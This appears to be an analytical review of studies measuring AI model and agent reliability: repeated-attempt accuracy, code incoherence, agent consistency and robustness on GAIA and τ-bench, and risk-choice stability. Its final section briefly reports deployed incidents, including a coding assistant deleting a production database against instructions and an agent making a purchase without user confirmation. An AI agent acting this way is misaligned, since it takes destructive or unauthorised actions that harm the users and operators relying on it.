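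Faisal gives single-attempt accuracies of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Gemini 4 Neon. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists the same three models in the same order at the top of the family score. Accuracy therefore identified the most stable model here, but it was a poor guide to how much the leaders would differ in stability, since Gemini 4 Carbon was also among the top five and completed only 80.5% of families.

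#### Mistakes that cluster in a few families

If the 16 answers were independent and each had a 96% chance of being right, a model would complete 52% of families, and at 98% it would complete 72%. The leading models did much better than these figures, so their mistakes must have clustered in particular families.

Astra's mistakes were strongly clustered. It got 2.2% of single answers wrong, an average of 0.35 per family of 16, but it made at least one mistake in only 7.6% of families. The families with mistakes therefore had between four and five wrong answers on average. If the mistakes had been occasional random slips, most of those families would have had only one.

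This pattern could arise because the model fails repeatedly on one variant, which would mean that it is sensitive to small changes in the question, or because it fails occasionally on all four, which would mean that it is unreliable even when the question stays the same. Kelly and colleagues define a pass^4 score for single prompts as well as for families, and comparing the two would help distinguish these causes.

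Clustering helps someone who repeatedly asks the same few questions, but not someone whose task involves many different ones. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could still fail most tasks with many steps. If each step is a new question, pass@1 is the right starting point for estimating this risk, and the family score adds little.

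Kelly and colleagues also measured family pass@4, which tests whether a model can succeed at least once over repeated attempts. Across 12 representative models, family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the stricter family score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Family pass@4 therefore barely distinguishes these models, even though some are far more dependable than others.

#### How the choice of questions affects the results

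Kelly and colleagues kept an original easy question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong in four attempts, so the results overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this selection could have made the exam slightly easier for OpenAI's models, which took the top two places.

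People also made mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models scored higher. Without repeated human answers to the variants, people and models can't be compared directly on the family score.

The exam also tests vision more than anything else. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) contain an image. The models were therefore at least about twice as likely to fail an image prompt as a text prompt. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text. A developer who works only with text could reasonably want a separate ranking on the 57 text families.

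### Comparing a model's programs with each other

All these scores require an answer key. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between a model's own programs could replace an answer key. They asked 16 models to write ten programs for each task in two collections of Python exercises, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks). For each task, they generated 1,000 inputs by altering existing test inputs. They then ran randomly chosen pairs of programs on those inputs and recorded how often the outputs differed.

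Incoherence is the probability that two of a model's programs give different outputs for the same input. If each input has one correct output, at least one of two programs that disagree must be wrong, so incoherence cannot be more than twice the error rate, the probability that a single program gives a wrong output. For example, if a model's programs disagree on 20% of inputs, at least 10% of its outputs must be wrong.

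Valentin and colleagues ranked the models by the share of tasks with no detected disagreement, and again by the share with no detected error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, which means that models moved by at most two places on average. An evaluator could therefore closely approximate the accuracy ranking on new exercises without waiting for someone to write correct solutions.

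It is less clear whether this accuracy ranking is based on pass@1, although the paper calls it that. The paper's formula for pass@1 uses one program per task, but the ranking counts tasks without any detected error, and the default was ten programs. If all ten had to be correct, the accuracy score was closer to pass^10. The study would then have measured both disagreement and accuracy on the same ten programs, and those two measures should be more closely related than disagreement and the accuracy of a single program.

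#### Errors that every program repeats

Incoherence predicts the order of models much better than it predicts whether a particular program is right. It detected 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. It missed the rest because the ten programs agreed on the same wrong outputs. On MBPP tasks where all the programs agreed, 19% of outputs were still wrong, compared with 30% across all tasks.

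The averages also set a lower bound on how often models repeat their errors. If each program independently has probability e of being wrong on an input, two programs disagree with probability at least 2e(1 − e), since they must disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. Incoherence averaged 12% on MBPP, far less than independent errors would produce. Even after allowing for the one comparison in ten that paired a program with itself, the averages imply that when one program was wrong on an input, a second program from the same model was also wrong at least 78% of the time on MBPP and at least 70% on HumanEval.

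The less accurate of two models can therefore be the more consistent one. On MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs disagreed on 10.0% of inputs and GPT-4o's on 11.2%, but Gemini had the higher error rate, 29.6% to 27.7%. Some of these errors may come from unclear exercise descriptions. If a description has two reasonable meanings, a model that always chooses the one the reference solution does not follow will be consistently wrong.

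Incoherence also depends on how randomly a model samples its words. When Valentin and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1, the share of faulty MBPP tasks they could detect rose from 54% to 81%. Comparing models at different temperatures would therefore be misleading.

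## Agent tests across successive model releases

Most experiments in the earlier sections, including Khanal and colleagues' long projects, compared models with each other and did not test whether models have become steadier as they have become more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by giving the same tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their figures partly support this, but the answer depends heavily on whether a repeated failure counts as reliable behaviour.

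### Reruns, paraphrases, faults and changed formats

The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The errors listed on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench include answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against its instructions.

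In the published protocol, each agent attempts every task five times in its original form. It then faces three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o writes five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- The test program makes some of the agent's tool calls fail, for example with a timeout or a server error.
- The test program changes the format of tools and data, for example by renaming flight_number to flightNumber or writing 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM.

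Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, so any variation between those models' runs had to come from other causes, such as rounding in the provider's hardware. The reasoning models ran at their default settings.

### The formulas, and a correction

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

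Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails. If four of five runs succeed, it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and if three succeed, it scores 0.04.

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the original tasks:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1)

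Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 46.7% of the original GAIA tasks and had a prompt robustness of 0.69, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, so its accuracy on the paraphrases was about 32%. Like prompt robustness, fault robustness and environment robustness (which covers the changed formats) are capped ratios.

The preprint calculated outcome consistency differently, dividing the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. The team explains on the project's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that this formula gave a score of zero to every task with both successes and failures. The old score was therefore just the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The team attributes the mistake to how it estimated the variance, but correcting the estimate alone would still have left those tasks at zero.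 The new formula divides by 0.25, the variance at a success rate of 50%, which gives those tasks partial credit.

The correction can only raise a task's score, so agents looked less consistent in the preprint than they do in the final paper. In a table from March 2026, outcome consistency on the 26 airline tasks ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. The final scores, which are averaged over both benchmarks and include newer models, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

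### Newer models are steadier, but by less than they are more accurate

Average accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest of the 15 models, to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.85 and prompt robustness from 0.83 to 0.90. The table compares more closely related models.

| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Overall reliability |
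|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 33.2% → 62.8% | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.74 → 0.84 |
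| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.86 |

Every score in the table rose. Many reliability scores started close to 1 and had less room to rise than accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the share of the gap to a perfect score that each new release closed. On GAIA, the newer models closed 44–61% of the gap in accuracy but only 18–38% of the gap in overall reliability. On τ-bench, they closed 37–53% of the accuracy gap and 26–50% of the reliability gap. Reliability improved less by this measure in all six comparisons, though two of the three differences on τ-bench were small.

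The team reports on the dashboard that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Opus 4.7 did score slightly lower overall than Opus 4.5 (0.84 against 0.85), but GPT-5.5 scored higher than the standard version of GPT-5.2, so the team may have been comparing it with the reasoning version of GPT-5.2.

#### Faults, formats and wording

Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for fault robustness, and 13 of them score at least 0.95 for environment robustness.

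The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate per tool call suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive retries. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). High scores are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would cope with frequent failures.

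Prompt robustness varied much more, from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording prompts hurts performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench because GAIA's tasks are open-ended. An agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start a completely different web search, whereas an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions.

Agents were also more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order of those actions. This affects anyone who audits an agent's work, even when the final result is correct.

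### How closely the scores follow accuracy

In the dashboard's figures, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at 0.92 across the 15 models. Much of this correlation comes from how the overall score is calculated, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that reliability is a separate property.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is one minus the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and its result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always states 100% confidence therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Most of the agents were overconfident on τ-bench. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the link between accuracy and overall reliability, and leaving it out of the average lowers the correlation to about 0.55.

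Across 15 models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.12 with prompt robustness. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.8 for outcome consistency and from about −0.4 to 0.6 for prompt robustness.

#### Consistent failure

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. But repeated failures also count as consistent. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku solved 12.9% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79.2%, yet both had an outcome consistency of 0.84.

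Under this formula, an agent with low accuracy always gets a fairly high outcome consistency score. For an agent with average accuracy m, outcome consistency is at least (2m − 1)². An agent with 12.9% accuracy therefore scores at least 0.55, while one with 50% accuracy can score zero.

Retention removes this advantage because it ignores tasks that the agent never solves. It can be calculated from the published scores. If C is outcome consistency and K is the number of runs per task, then:

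pass^2 = accuracy − K(1 − C) / (4(K − 1))

Dividing pass^2 by accuracy gives the chance that a successful run would be followed by another. The table shows this figure for the τ-bench results on Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | pass^2 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 11.5% | 56% |
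| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 52.6% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 73.1% | 92% |

The calculation uses three runs per task, although the protocol specifies five. The accuracies correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78 runs (26 tasks × 3), and no whole number of successes out of 130 runs (26 × 5) would give them.

The three models have similar outcome consistency but very different retention. The same is true of all 15 agents on GAIA, where accuracy correlates only weakly with outcome consistency (0.31) but strongly with retention (0.89). So agents that solved more tasks were also much better at repeating their successes. The correlation with retention is the same with three or five runs per agent, as long as every agent has the same number. Zhou and colleagues found almost no such relation on programming exercises, so the relation may depend on the kind of task,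 or on including models as weak as Claude 3 Haiku.

### Weak points in the design

With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, the difference in accuracy between two agents near 80% has a standard error of about eight points, by Wang's rule of thumb. The outcome consistency scores in the last table differ by a single task at each step, so they provide no evidence that GPT-5.5 is more consistent than GPT-5.2.

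Capping the ratios at 1 hides improvements. Claude 3 Haiku had a prompt robustness of 1.00 on τ-bench, which could mean that paraphrasing made no difference or that it raised the model's accuracy. The cap also makes stable agents look slightly fragile. If chance alone raises an agent's accuracy by 10% half the time and lowers it by 10% the other half, its capped score averages 0.95.

Some of the paraphrases may have been easier than the originals. In one example, the original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either. Any gain from such hints could offset losses on other tasks, but the cap would keep the score from rising above 1.

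For each benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. They acknowledge that another scaffold could give quite different results. On Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, the same research group reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a different benchmark, CORE-Bench, with a scaffold that used Claude Code, especially after the group corrected some grading errors.

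The GAIA scaffold also leaked information. Agents could find the answers in a file stored next to the task or in online copies of the benchmark, and a file path revealed which benchmark they were working on. The team fixed these leaks for the final version, so the GAIA results there are not directly comparable with those in the preprint.

### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can report full confidence every time and be right. They accept this argument for perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. They argue that while agents remain imperfect,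 those with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail and how well they cope with minor changes.

The GAIA results give each side some support. The four most accurate agents solved between 68.5% and 79.2% of the tasks. Their outcome consistency was 0.83 or 0.84, so plain reruns barely distinguished them, even though they were all well below 100%. But their prompt robustness ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. Agents with lower accuracy differed more. Among the four that solved between 30% and 35% of tasks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.73 and prompt robustness from 0.71 to 1.00.

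The accuracy an agent needs also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. They say it may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but would be unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

### Choices under risk, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

Mikaelson and colleagues found a clearer improvement across releases, on a much simpler task. A model chooses between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The payment at which it switches from the gamble to the sure option is its certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model switches at about 10 tokens, the gamble's average value, and a cautious one switches at a lower payment.

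They measure sampling stability as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across reruns of the same prompt. They measure perturbation stability as the largest difference between certainty equivalents when they change a detail of the prompt, such as the order of the options or the format of the answer. Both measure spread, so a lower figure means a steadier model.

The tests covered 15 OpenAI models from five generations, starting with GPT-4. Both kinds of spread mostly shrank with each generation, except in a few of the smaller models around GPT-5.4. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones of the same generation.

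The study does not measure accuracy, but the full-size models also moved towards risk neutrality. Their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, a value Mikaelson and colleagues treat as exactly neutral. They think newer models are steadier because these models calculate the gamble's average value, which stays the same however the question is phrased. Older models came closer to neutrality when the prompt made the calculation easier, for example by asking them to reason first, which supports this explanation.

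This explanation resembles Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that stability comes from mastering a task. However, models can be stable without maximising the average payoff. In scenarios where a bad outcome had a fixed consequence, such as a bridge closure, models avoided the risk and hardly changed their choices when the wording changed. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation lets it apply one clear rule, whichever rule that is.

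Rewording the token game barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choices, but in a similar game with dollars, the model went from risk neutral at an average payoff of $10 to noticeably cautious at $10 million.

Claude Opus 5 was the least steady of the four recent models, with a sampling spread of 0.312 tokens, compared with 0.034 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, which contradicts these figures. The trend across generations comes from a single gamble and one company's models, so it is weak evidence about agents that carry out long tasks.

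### Evidence from deployed systems

Evidence from systems in actual use consists mostly of individual incidents. Rabanser and colleagues describe five:

- Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.
- OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.
- A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.
- Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.
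- Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts and became hostile in long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length.

Rabanser and colleagues match the first three incidents to their measures and conclude that systematic testing could have revealed each weakness before release. But they made these matches after the incidents and did not test any of the three systems. Some of the matches are also doubtful. For example, the researchers suggest that low outcome consistency would have exposed the New York chatbot, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same illegal advice is perfectly consistent.

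Incident reports cannot show how often a system fails, because they omit the number of similar requests it handled correctly. They also omit each system's single-attempt accuracy, so they cannot show whether more accurate systems are more stable in use.

Engineers in other fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents, because users can give them almost any request and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure. A company that handles many similar requests could still usefully record, for each model release, how often equivalent requests lead to the same correct result. Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Mikaelson and colleagues report such data.
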